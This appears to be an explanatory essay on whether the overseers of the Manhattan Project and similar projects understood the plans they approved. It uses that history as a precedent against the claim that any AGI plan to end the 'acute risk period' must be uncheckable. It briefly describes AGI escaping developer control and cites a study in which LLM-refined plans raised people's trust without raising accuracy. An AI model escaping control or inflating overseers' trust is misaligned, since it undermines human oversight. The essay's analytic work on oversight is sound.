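# World-changing projects whose overseers understood the plan, and whether they are a precedent for AI

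## What is the argument from history, and what would count as understanding a plan?

The argument from history is a reply to some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk, who hold that any plan strong enough to make the world safe from dangerous AI would be too complex for humans to check. It rests on four twentieth-century projects: the Manhattan Project, the eradication of smallpox, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the nuclear nonproliferation regime. All four changed the world, and the people in charge seem to have understood what they were approving. If so, a plan can have very large effects and still be comprehensible.

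### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

The pessimistic claim comes from a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers expect that an AGI with the wrong goals would escape its developers' control and cause a global catastrophe. One careful developer cannot remove that danger, because less careful ones will eventually learn to build the same thing. The *acute risk period* lasts from when some developer could first build such an AI until something makes that impossible. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, uses the term more broadly for the whole period in which people can destroy civilization, by nuclear war as well as by AI.

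The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has long argued that the first step is to end the period in which a catastrophe might happen in any given year. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) argued that people need a stable period in which to settle what a good long-run future looks like, and that they will not get one until this danger ends. MIRI thought that ending it would probably take some new technology, and expected developers to reach that technology soonest with the help of an AGI that they had limited to a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

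A *pivotal act* is a single action, usually done with a powerful AI, that ends the acute risk period. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, whose usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI models. Yudkowsky does not recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. LessWrong's entry on the term keeps the definition narrow so that people can't stretch it to cover work that is merely useful. It compares the future to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would not qualify, though it would be very welcome.

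Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism, makes the claim at issue, that no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and enough to save the world once they have checked it. Eric Drexler is among those who dispute this. His *The Open Agency Model* describes AI systems with written-out plans that people may, with caveats, be able to read.

### The four projects

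The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946 and at its peak involved about 130,000 people, according to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, intensified from 1967, removed the disease from nature within about a decade. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut and later to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The nonproliferation regime rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under it, most states forgo nuclear weapons and in return keep access to civil nuclear power.

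None of these projects was a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, because no AI took part and each consisted of thousands of separate actions spread over years. They look more like what *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends instead, a change of course that many people and institutions bring about together. According to the post, this requires more coordination but may be more practicable and involve less extreme risk-taking. MIRI has moved some way in this direction. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that a "megaproject" by humanity to end the acute risk period had come to seem more possible.

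### The argument in premises

Call an *overseer* any person or body with the authority to approve, fund, change or stop a project. The argument then runs:

1. The four projects changed the world on a very large scale.
2. The overseers of each project understood its plan.
3. Therefore a plan can have very large effects without being beyond its overseers' understanding.

The conclusion needs only one good case, because a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that "large effects require incomprehensible plans." If the record showed that the overseers of one project largely didn't understand its plan, the other three would still support the conclusion. For the same reason, four good cases prove hardly more than one does.

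Premise 1 looks safe, though "very large" covers several kinds of effect. A pivotal act has to end a danger, and smallpox eradication comes closest to that among the projects listed. The Manhattan Project created a danger, while the Montreal Protocol and the nonproliferation regime contain dangers only as long as governments keep up the effort. A pessimist could therefore grant that the projects were enormous and still deny that any of them did what AI would require. Premise 2 is the one that needs historical research, and it cannot be tested until "understood" is defined.

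A *legible plan* is one whose goal, reasons for working, steps, likely harms and signs of failure can be stated and checked by its overseers, or by independent experts they appoint. The four projects can at most answer the objection that a legible plan could never be big enough. They do not show that such a plan exists for AI. Engineers have built many sound bridges, but a person who doubts that a particular strait can be bridged will still want to see a design. Whether a legible plan is available for AI depends on facts about AI, which the history of vaccines or refrigerants cannot supply.

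### Who appeals to these precedents, and how

Writers who cite these cases mostly do so for a different purpose. Aaron Scher, who works on treaty proposals at MIRI, gave a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, on an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Scher (2025) listed as precedents the American-Soviet arms control agreements, the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. He did not list smallpox or the Manhattan Project.

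Scher claimed only that similar things "have been done before to some extent", which is enough to answer someone who calls the regulation of AI unthinkable. Several differences make AI harder to regulate. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. AI becomes both more useful and more dangerous as it grows more powerful, and most people do not yet see it as a weapon. There is also far more money at stake. Scher compared a CFC market of roughly $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia, the chipmaker. The first figure measures a market and the second a company's share value, and Scher's own guess at the gap between the industries was smaller, at one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold. One difference makes AI easier to regulate. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that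 nobody can control would kill its owner too, so states have less reason to want one.

Other documents from the same circle differ in tone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft agreement explains that the agreement's first article, which bans the development of superintelligence, is modeled on Article I of the NPT. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, carries a draft treaty whose commentary, *Article I*, also cites the NPT. The site's page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* goes further than Scher does. It says of a treaty backed by force, "This method has worked before", and cites eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war and the American strike on Iran in June 2025. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence for the method, because deterrence and luck may explain it as well as any treaty can.

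MIRI, the organisation behind *AGI Ruin*, can consistently rely on these precedents while denying that anyone could check an AGI's plan to save the world. Yudkowsky's claim is about what an AGI might produce that people could not have devised themselves. The plan MIRI puts forward for governments to read is a treaty, which people would draft and carry out.

Appeals to nuclear history are also common outside MIRI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes international control over the computing power that AI needs, ranks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with its inspectors, and the equivalent regime for chemical weapons, as the strongest precedents for enforceable rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* cites the Montreal Protocol for its universal ratification and the Manhattan Project for its secrecy. Citing the Manhattan Project for secrecy fits poorly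 with any argument about understanding, since secrecy reduces the number of people who could check a plan. The project is a doubtful precedent even for secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord has documented how Soviet spies got through the project's security.

These writers want to know whether states can agree on controls and enforce them. Scher uses "verification" to mean finding out whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it, for example whether China has a hidden data centre. Checking a plan means judging, before or during its execution, whether it will do what its overseers want. A government might verify that everyone had complied with a treaty, yet the treaty could still be useless. The argument from history is about checking plans, and it is best read as a composite of cases that different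 people cite for different purposes.

### Five questions

An overseer understands a plan, for the purposes of premise 2, if the overseer can answer five questions about it and has some means of testing the answers:

1. What is the goal?
2. Why should the plan work?
3. What are the steps, and what will they cost?
4. What harm may it do?
5. What would show that it is failing while it can still be stopped?

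Funders of research already ask much the same things. DARPA, the American defence research agency, examines every proposed programme with a set of questions called the *Heilmeier Catechism*, which its former director George Heilmeier drew up. Proposers must first state their objectives using "absolutely no jargon". In the version on Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they must then explain why the approach should succeed, what the risks and payoffs are, how much money and time it will take, and what the "midterm and final 'exams'" will be. These questions closely match the ones above, except for the last. A funder can use a midterm exam to decide whether to go on paying. The fifth question above also requires bad news to arrive early enough to be of use, which matters little for a research grant but a great deal for a project that might do irreversible damage.

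An answer has to be specific enough to be wrong. "Stop every chain of smallpox transmission" is specific enough to answer the first question, but "make the world safe" is not, because no observation would show that the plan had missed that goal. To answer the second question, the overseer needs a causal account that someone could challenge, not just confidence that clever people have worked on the plan.

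The five questions require about as much understanding as a competent board would want before it committed money and lives, and they allow for surprises as long as the overseers would notice them in time. Yudkowsky's list refers to a stricter standard, an action sequence whose effects a person can *fully* understand before it begins. No overseer of any large human project has met that standard, nor has any patient who signed a consent form. It would make premise 2 false of all four projects, and of most projects of any size. If overseers only had to be able to name the goal, premise 2 would be true but uninteresting.

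### Three ways of relying on a plan

A patient whose surgeon recommends replacing a heart valve might agree in one of three ways. A patient who happens to be a cardiologist can understand the plan personally, by reading the scans and reaching the same conclusion unaided. More often the patient relies on an independent expert, taking the scans to a second doctor who has no stake in the operation and asking whether it is necessary, what could go wrong and what to watch for afterwards. Or the patient may simply trust the planner and sign because the surgeon seems capable. All three patients may have the same operation with the same result, but their outcomes would have differed if the surgeon had been mistaken or dishonest.

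In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic account of a patient's position when they cannot read their own scans. He argued that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are unusual because they bear on the expert's competence and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig thought it was rational, and often unavoidable, to defer to experts in this way, because anyone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

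Hardwig's account also casts doubt on the distinction between the second patient and the third. Hardwig observed that anyone who consults another doctor to check the first has only "extended and refined" the dependence on experts. If that is all a second opinion does, an overseer who appoints a review committee is trusting strangers just as much as one who takes the planner's word.

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman supplied what is needed to keep the two apart. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when the agreement of a second expert should make a novice more confident, and answered with a piece of probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that the operation is necessary, X the event that the first doctor believes H, and Y the event that the second does. How far the two opinions together should move the patient depends on how much likelier they are if H is true than if it is false:

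P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor on the right is the weight of the first opinion alone. The second is what the second opinion adds. If the second doctor is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second factor equals 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. This holds whether the second doctor agrees every time or only 40 percent of the time. Goldman calls someone in this position a "non-discriminating reflector".

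Suppose, for illustration, that the surgeon recommends the operation to 90 percent of patients who need it and 30 percent of those who do not. A recommendation then triples the odds that the patient needs the operation, so a patient who began at even odds should now be 75 percent confident. If a junior colleague endorses 95 percent of the surgeon's recommendations, whether or not they are sound, that endorsement should not change the patient's confidence. If an outside doctor endorses 90 percent of the sound recommendations but only 30 percent of the unsound ones, that doctor's endorsement triples the odds again, to nine to one, and the patient can be 90 percent confident.

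A reviewer can be independent in this sense without starting from scratch. Goldman allowed that a second expert may begin with the first one's reasons, as long as the second looks for objections that the first never considered and would have withheld agreement if any of them had held up. A committee can therefore be a real check even if it reads the planner's own report, but it is a more doubtful one if its members depend on the planner for their income. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

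Overseers who lack the expertise can still assess some parts of a plan themselves. Goldman pointed out that a layperson may be unable to judge a statement at one time but easily able to at another. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right town can see whether it happens. If planners commit to early, visible results, overseers can check them in the same way, so the fifth question depends least on technical knowledge. Overseers can also listen to the experts argue. If one side answers every objection and the other does not, a listener who cannot judge the evidence has some reason to prefer the first, although Goldman warned that people easily mistake a polished performance for mastery of the subject.

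For premise 2, overseers count as understanding a plan if they understand it themselves or rely on independent experts, but not if they simply trust the planner. Trust can be reasonable, as Hardwig argued, and it usually is with a surgeon who has a long record. But someone who only trusts the planner has no way to catch a bad plan that the planner believes in, or a harmful one that the planner has disguised. Trust can also rise for poor reasons. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study of plans written by large language models, found that explanations from the model made people better at judging its plans but hardly changed how much they trusted it. When the model refined its plans, trust tended to rise but accuracy did not improve.

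In its 2017 appeal, MIRI proposed a variant that is harder to classify. It asked that developers understand their AGI well enough to say which problems each part was working on, and to state and check every assumption behind their belief that it was safe. Developers who could do this would have grounds for relying on the system's plans without being able to follow them. They would be trusting the planner, though with much better support than a patient who trusts a doctor for their bedside manner.

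Another difficulty is that often no single person understands the whole of a large project. Hardwig described a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, many of whom could not have said how a given number in it was obtained. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without holding the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the group. An overseer can likewise be a group, and it is enough if its members and the experts they appoint can answer the five questions between them. Somebody must still see how the answers fit together, because the harm from one step may depend on another step that a different specialist approved.

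A mistake also doesn't prove a failure to understand. An overseer may give clear answers to all five questions, have independent experts test them, and still be wrong about the cost or how long the work will take. The evidence that counts against premise 2 is evidence that the overseers could not have answered at the time, or that nobody outside the project could have told them the answers were bad. Memoirs and official histories are poor guides to what overseers understood, because a plan that worked looks clearer afterwards than it did to the people who had to approve it. The reports, budgets and objections that overseers had when they made the decision are better evidence.

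## How much did the people who approved the Manhattan Project understand?

Many of the papers that the Manhattan Project's overseers read before they committed money still exist, so we can examine what they knew at the time without relying on memoirs. President Franklin Roosevelt and a handful of officials approved the bomb in stages, starting with a little research in 1939, then a larger research programme, and finally the factories. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. The programme that Roosevelt approved in December 1942 had an estimated cost of about $400 million.

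### Reviews before the money

The idea that a bomb might be practical came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham. In March 1940 they wrote a memorandum for the British government in two parts, one with the calculations and one for readers who knew no physics. They estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Their figure was far too low, but they were right that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons, so an aircraft could carry it. In the part for lay readers, they warned British officials five years before Hiroshima that the wind would spread radioactive material and that using such a bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians.

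The British government then set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the question. In a draft report of July 1941, they concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Gosling (2010), in the official history *The Manhattan Project*, credits this report with turning the American effort around. The committee recommended obtaining the uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. It dismissed the alternatives, including the electromagnetic process and the use of plutonium, an artificial element that forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Following that advice would have seriously set back the American project, because the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and the uranium in the Hiroshima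 bomb came largely through the electromagnetic process.

American reviewers had been less encouraging. In the spring of 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science office, had asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess uranium research. A committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported in May that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. A second panel, told to consider the engineering, could promise no immediate applications either. Both reports disappointed Bush. After reading a draft of the British MAUD report, he commissioned a third, partly to check the British figures. In November Compton's committee reported that somewhere between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million.

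Goldman's test of a second opinion is whether the reviewer would have withheld agreement from a bad plan. American reviewers twice declined to promise a usable bomb, and their discouraging forecast about 1945 turned out to be correct. It is partly fair to say that Bush kept appointing committees until one gave him the answer he wanted. Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist who sat on the first committee, was lobbying for faster work, and his laboratory stood to receive some of the money. But Bush had new evidence when he asked for the third time, and Compton's group was still less optimistic than the British.

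On 9 October 1941, without waiting for the third report, Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace at the White House on the British findings and the likely cost and duration, stressing how uncertain it all was. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to move to production without returning for permission. Responsibility for broad policy passed to the Top Policy Group, which consisted of Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, and the chemist James Conant, who was president of Harvard. Wallace, Stimson and Marshall were laymen who relied on Bush, Conant and the committees behind them.

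It is hard to establish how much Roosevelt himself understood. The surviving papers show what his advisers told him and that he set a limit on what they could do, but not how carefully he read the reports. He kept no diary, seldom explained himself, and handed the reports back. He took almost two months to answer the November 1941 findings, and his reply was a handwritten note that gave his OK and advised Bush to keep the document in Bush's own safe.

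By late 1942 the open questions had more to do with manufacturing than with physics. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had taken command in September, sent a new committee of engineers, led by Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to visit the laboratories. Three members worked for DuPont, the chemical company that Groves was pressing to build the plutonium works. DuPont's managers were resisting the job, which eased the conflict of interest, and had warned Groves that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. The committee ranked gaseous diffusion first. It advised against a full-scale electromagnetic plant, despite an impassioned presentation by Lawrence, whose method it was. Conant disagreed about the electromagnetic plant, and he and the committee worked out a compromise.

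The reviewers missed some things. That autumn, the project's scientific executive committee discovered that Compton was building an experimental reactor under the stands of a football stadium in Chicago. He had not told the committee or Groves. Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger to the city. The reactor ran successfully on 2 December, a day after Groves told DuPont to start designing the full-scale plant.

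### The report of 15 December 1942

The best evidence of what the overseers understood is the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). Bush signed it for the Military Policy Committee, the small group of officers and scientists that supervised the project, and addressed it to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall. All three approved it, and Roosevelt did so on 28 December. The report is fewer than thirty typed pages long, and a reader who knew no physics could follow nearly all of it.

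In December 1942, Bush told the overseers that a bomb would need more material than earlier estimates had suggested. In March, Bush (1942) had written in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that a bomb would apparently be more powerful than expected and need less material. By June the estimate was 5 to 10 kilograms. Theorists working under Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley then found that a bomb would need about twice as much as they had thought, and Bush raised the figure to between 15 and 25 kilograms. He explained that the country would have to pay for much larger plants and get little military advantage in return, because a small bomb would have done all the damage the military needed, but it now seemed that a small bomb would not explode at all.

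Bush also explained why the programme was still paying for several methods at once. In June he had hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months. He had dropped only the centrifuge, and it did not seem safe to drop another. The engineers gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance of success, at about $150 million. Reactors making plutonium, at about $100 million, might succeed first, but nobody was yet certain that plutonium would explode. A small $10 million electromagnetic plant would quickly supply some uranium-235 for measurements.

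The forecasts included degrees of confidence. Bush saw an "extremely small" chance of producing one bomb a month, the desired rate, before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the end of June 1945. The physicists put the odds that uranium-235 would explode at 95 percent or better, and thought they could be surer only with a full explosive charge of it.

| | Expected in December 1942 | What happened |
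|---|---|---|
| Material for an efficient bomb | 25 kg | About 64 kg of uranium at Hiroshima, about 6 kg of plutonium at Nagasaki |
| Explosive power | About 12,500 tons of TNT | Roughly 15,000 and 21,000 tons |
| Cost | About $400 million | About $2.2 billion |
| First bombs | Good chance by the end of June 1945 | First test in July 1945, first use in August |
| Uranium-235 explodes | 95 percent or better | It did |
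| Plutonium explodes | Highly probable, unproven | It did, after a change of design |
| German programme | Possibly six months to a year ahead | Never close to a bomb |

The dates were the most accurate of these forecasts. The date Bush gave a "good chance" of meeting was off by about five weeks, after two and a half years of work on processes that nobody had ever run at scale. The estimate of explosive power was also close, though partly by luck, since the amounts of material in the two bombs were very different from the amount Bush described.

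The cost estimate in the December report was $400 million, less than a fifth of the eventual figure. Gosling gives the estimate as $500 million, which would make the error slightly smaller. Bush warned that nobody could estimate the exact amount "even approximately because of the many completely unknown factors". Wallace and Stimson therefore knew the estimate was uncertain, but they can't have known how far off it was. A good part of the gap came from the electromagnetic plant, which Bush had listed at $10 million and expected to grow. By the end of 1945 the government had spent nearly half a billion dollars on it. A peacetime legislature might well have stopped the project, but hardly any legislators knew enough to try.

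Bush's group was wrong about German progress, the main reason for hurrying. They admitted that they had almost no real information and that any comparison was close to "pure speculation". The case for skipping ordinary precautions depended on how far the Germans had got, though the engineering did not. To save time, Groves went straight from the laboratory to full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage, which led to repeated shutdowns and a great deal of troubleshooting.

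Bush also wrote that without the highest priority for materials and staff, delays might make it inadvisable to continue the project for use in the war. This gave the overseers a condition for stopping that they could check, early enough to act on it.

Bush explained the dangers in much less detail. In a passage on the plutonium reactors, he asked the government to take over the contractors' liability for accidents. He wrote that the chances of one possible accident were "very slight", but that it "would involve the complete destruction of life within a large area". He did not explain what would cause it, how large the area might be, or how anyone had estimated the chances. The planners did respond to the reactors' hazards by considering a move from Tennessee to an isolated place, and they eventually built the main reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. But Wallace, Stimson and Marshall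 were given nothing about the danger that they or an expert of their own could have checked, and they trusted the planners on this point.

Bush covered three of the five questions an overseer should be able to answer: how the plan would work, what steps it involved and how it might fail. He covered them about as well as anyone could have asked in 1942. He wrote much less about the goal. He wanted one very powerful bomb, with others to follow, which might end the war quickly if the enemy was already wavering. He named no target and did not mention the civilian deaths that Frisch and Peierls had warned about in 1940.

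### How the parallel routes saved the project

The decision to keep several methods going proved useful in the summer of 1944. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had been designing two kinds of plutonium bomb and giving priority to the simpler one. Measurements then confirmed an earlier warning by the chemist Glenn Seaborg that reactor plutonium would contain a contaminant. This would have set off the simpler bomb too early and ruined the explosion, so the laboratory gave up that design on 17 July. The only remaining way to use plutonium was a much harder design, which the Department of Energy says looked like a "long shot".

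Groves brought Marshall a revised timetable three weeks later, on 7 August. He promised bombs of the harder design in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well, and was more certain of a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. Because the uranium plants were already under way, Marshall had to accept only a delay and a smaller supply. If the project had relied on plutonium alone, he would have had to choose between an unproven design and no bomb. Oppenheimer, who now directed Los Alamos, reorganized the laboratory around the harder design, and his scientists tested it successfully in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

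The planners had made a serious technical mistake, but this does not show that the overseers misunderstood the plan. The overseers had known since 1942 that any single method might fail, and had spent heavily to guard against that. When one did fail, the planners detected the failure by measurement and told the overseers within weeks, in time for them to act.

### The atmosphere and Castle Bravo

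Building a second plant does not protect against some dangers. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of Oppenheimer's theorists at Berkeley, asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon calculated that this would not happen.

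Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the full argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the bombs had gone off. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air radiates it away. A reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition, including very high rates for nuclear reactions that nobody had measured, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the temperature where the two were closest, the margin was not wide. They argued that a kind of energy loss they had left out would widen it, and that bombs of the size then in view could not heat enough air anyway. Even so, they recommended more work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

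It is unclear what the overseers heard about this. Robert Serber, who was at Berkeley that summer, recalled that Oppenheimer mentioned the question to Compton, that it got into a document sent to Washington, and that people there kept asking about it afterwards. The line about the destruction of life in the December 1942 report seems more likely to refer to a reactor accident than to this question, since it comes in a passage about reactors and mentions a large area, not the whole earth. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the odds of catastrophe had been above about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such odds. If Compton's account is right, a physicist on the project decided how much risk to the world was acceptable, and its overseers had no part in the decision.

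The scientists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but a later test, Castle Bravo, is a reason for caution about such calculations. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, American weapon designers exploded a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that the more common of the two forms of lithium in the fuel was inert. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

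The Bravo test took place after the Manhattan Project had ended and a civilian commission had taken charge, so it is evidence about expert review rather than about Stimson or Marshall. The designers were as able as any in the world and had years of experience that the Berkeley group lacked, but a reviewer who shared their assumption about lithium would have confirmed the wrong answer. The atmosphere calculation was more robust in one respect, because it was meant to find a limit that would hold even if some details were wrong, while the Bravo prediction was a best estimate that depended on having listed every reaction. An overseer who knows no physics can ask which of the two an expert is offering. The answer matters most when an error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two and a half, would leave nobody to correct it.

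### The people who paid for the bomb

Many of those who worked on the project learned its purpose from the radio after Hiroshima, according to Gosling. This has little bearing on whether overseers understood the plan, since workers such as electricians in Tennessee had no authority over it. Congress, however, was an overseer, because it funded the project and could have cut off the money.

The War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) candidly describes how officials handled Congress. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote it to Stimson on 25 February, when the project had spent $1.2 billion. The money had come from general appropriations for Army engineering and for speeding up production. Stimson had spoken to the Speaker and the leaders of the House about a year earlier, and officials had described the project "in a general way" to a subcommittee in secret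 session. Other members heard only rumours of waste. The department refused to let a Senate committee on war spending, chaired by Harry Truman, visit the Hanford site.

The day before he wrote, Patterson had gone with Groves to see three members of the House appropriations subcommittees. One of them, Albert Engel, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other highly qualified people supported it and the most capable industrial companies in the country were doing the work. These were the kind of reasons Hardwig described. They concerned the experts' competence and added nothing to the case for the plan. Patterson proposed to give Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

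So almost all members of Congress were trusting the planner and could not have caught a bad plan. Officials turned away or won over the few who tried to look into the project. Secrecy also sped up the work, because Groves did not have to defend his choices politically. For him, this was what Gosling calls a "blessing in disguise". If the Manhattan Project had informed oversight, it came from perhaps half a dozen people in the executive branch.

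### What Truman understood

Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died. He had been vice president for less than three months, and Roosevelt had not told him about the bomb. He had asked about the project as a senator, but Slavin's *When the president said yes to the bomb* recounts that Stimson would not let him review it. On 25 April Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing. Stimson's paper for the meeting, the *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), begins by saying that within four months the country would probably have a bomb that could destroy a city.

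Popular histories usually treat the atomic bombings as Truman's decision. *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), a review of James M. Scott's new book on the bombings, for example, describes him as making the decision after only a few months in office. The historian Alex Wellerstein disputes this in his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*. In a short summary of his case, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, he argues that the president "more likely than not" believed Hiroshima was a military base. On this account, Truman learned that it was a city on 8 August, two days after the attack, and had no warning of the second bomb, which fell on Nagasaki the next day.

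Wellerstein's explanation centres on Kyoto, the old capital, which was at the top of the target list. Stimson worked persistently to have it removed. According to Ross's account of the argument in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima when pressing his case. Truman agreed and, on Wellerstein's reading, thought that he had chosen a military base over a city. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that "the target will be a purely military one", and that he and Stimson had settled on soldiers and sailors, not women and children. In *Q&A*, an interview with Thomas (2026), Wellerstein said that this entry persuaded him of this reading once he stopped assuming that Truman was being misleading in it.

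Other documents fit the same reading. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling Truman that civilians would die. A sample announcement that officials gave Truman in advance named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Wellerstein has found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order for the strikes, which Stimson and Marshall approved. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told his cabinet of his horror at killing "all those kids".

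One objection is that much of the case rests on gaps in the record, and most historians assume that someone must have shown the president such an important order. Wellerstein accepts that some conversations have left no trace. Mitchell (2021), in *Countdown to Hiroshima*, raises another possible explanation for the journal entry, asking whether Truman knew that the targets were the centres of cities or was "lying to himself and history". Stimson had told him in his April paper what one bomb could do to a city. According to Stimson's diary, he told Truman on 6 June that he was afraid the Air Force would leave Japan so bombed out that the new weapon would have no fair background against which to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood. That exchange is difficult to reconcile with the idea that Truman pictured an isolated base, although it took place seven weeks before the last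 of the talks about Kyoto.

Reviewers have generally found Wellerstein persuasive. In the review *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former CIA official, thinks the case is strong and borrows a political scientist's phrase for what Truman did, "deciding without actually choosing". But the claim that Truman misunderstood what Hiroshima was depends heavily on one journal entry, and the evidence supports little more than Wellerstein's own "more likely than not".

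Whoever is right about Truman's state of mind, the overseers understood the use of the bomb much less well than the engineering. Groves described Truman's role as one of "noninterference" with existing plans. Roosevelt had followed the project from the start but was out of touch with its planning by the end. Groves recalled years later that in late December 1944 Roosevelt asked about using the bomb on Germany, which the timetable had by then ruled out. Stimson and Marshall knew that Hiroshima was a city. Truman, who had the most authority, may not have known, and with only three days between the two attacks he had almost no time to learn from the first.

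### The short monopoly

Stimson was far clearer about what would happen after the war. In the *Memorandum discussed with the President* he told Truman that no other country could build the bomb for some years, but the American lead would almost certainly not last. Scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process, and they would probably find easier and cheaper methods. Smaller nations, "or even groups", might one day build a bomb in secret and use it without warning. Controlling the weapon would require rights of inspection that no government had contemplated.

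In December 1942, Bush's committee pointed out that reactors built for electric power would also produce an explosive, and that controlling uranium ore did not look like an easy way to control the technology. The committee asked Roosevelt for instructions on the postwar question, which until then had been left "entirely in the air".

The overseers heard conflicting forecasts of how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought it would take the Soviet Union closer to twenty years. As late as the summer of 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

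Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and a young American physicist, Theodore Hall, independently passed on information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Moscow got the design despite the secrecy that kept Engel from learning what he was paying for. But the spies probably saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, and Stimson's reasons for expecting a short monopoly would have been valid without them.

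Some advisers gave the overseers a good forecast of the bomb's aftermath, but the overseers had no plan for dealing with it. In April 1945, Stimson proposed appointing a committee. By the time the United States offered the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, in June 1946, it had used two bombs and Soviet scientists were working on their own.

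## Was smallpox eradicated by the plan its overseers had approved?

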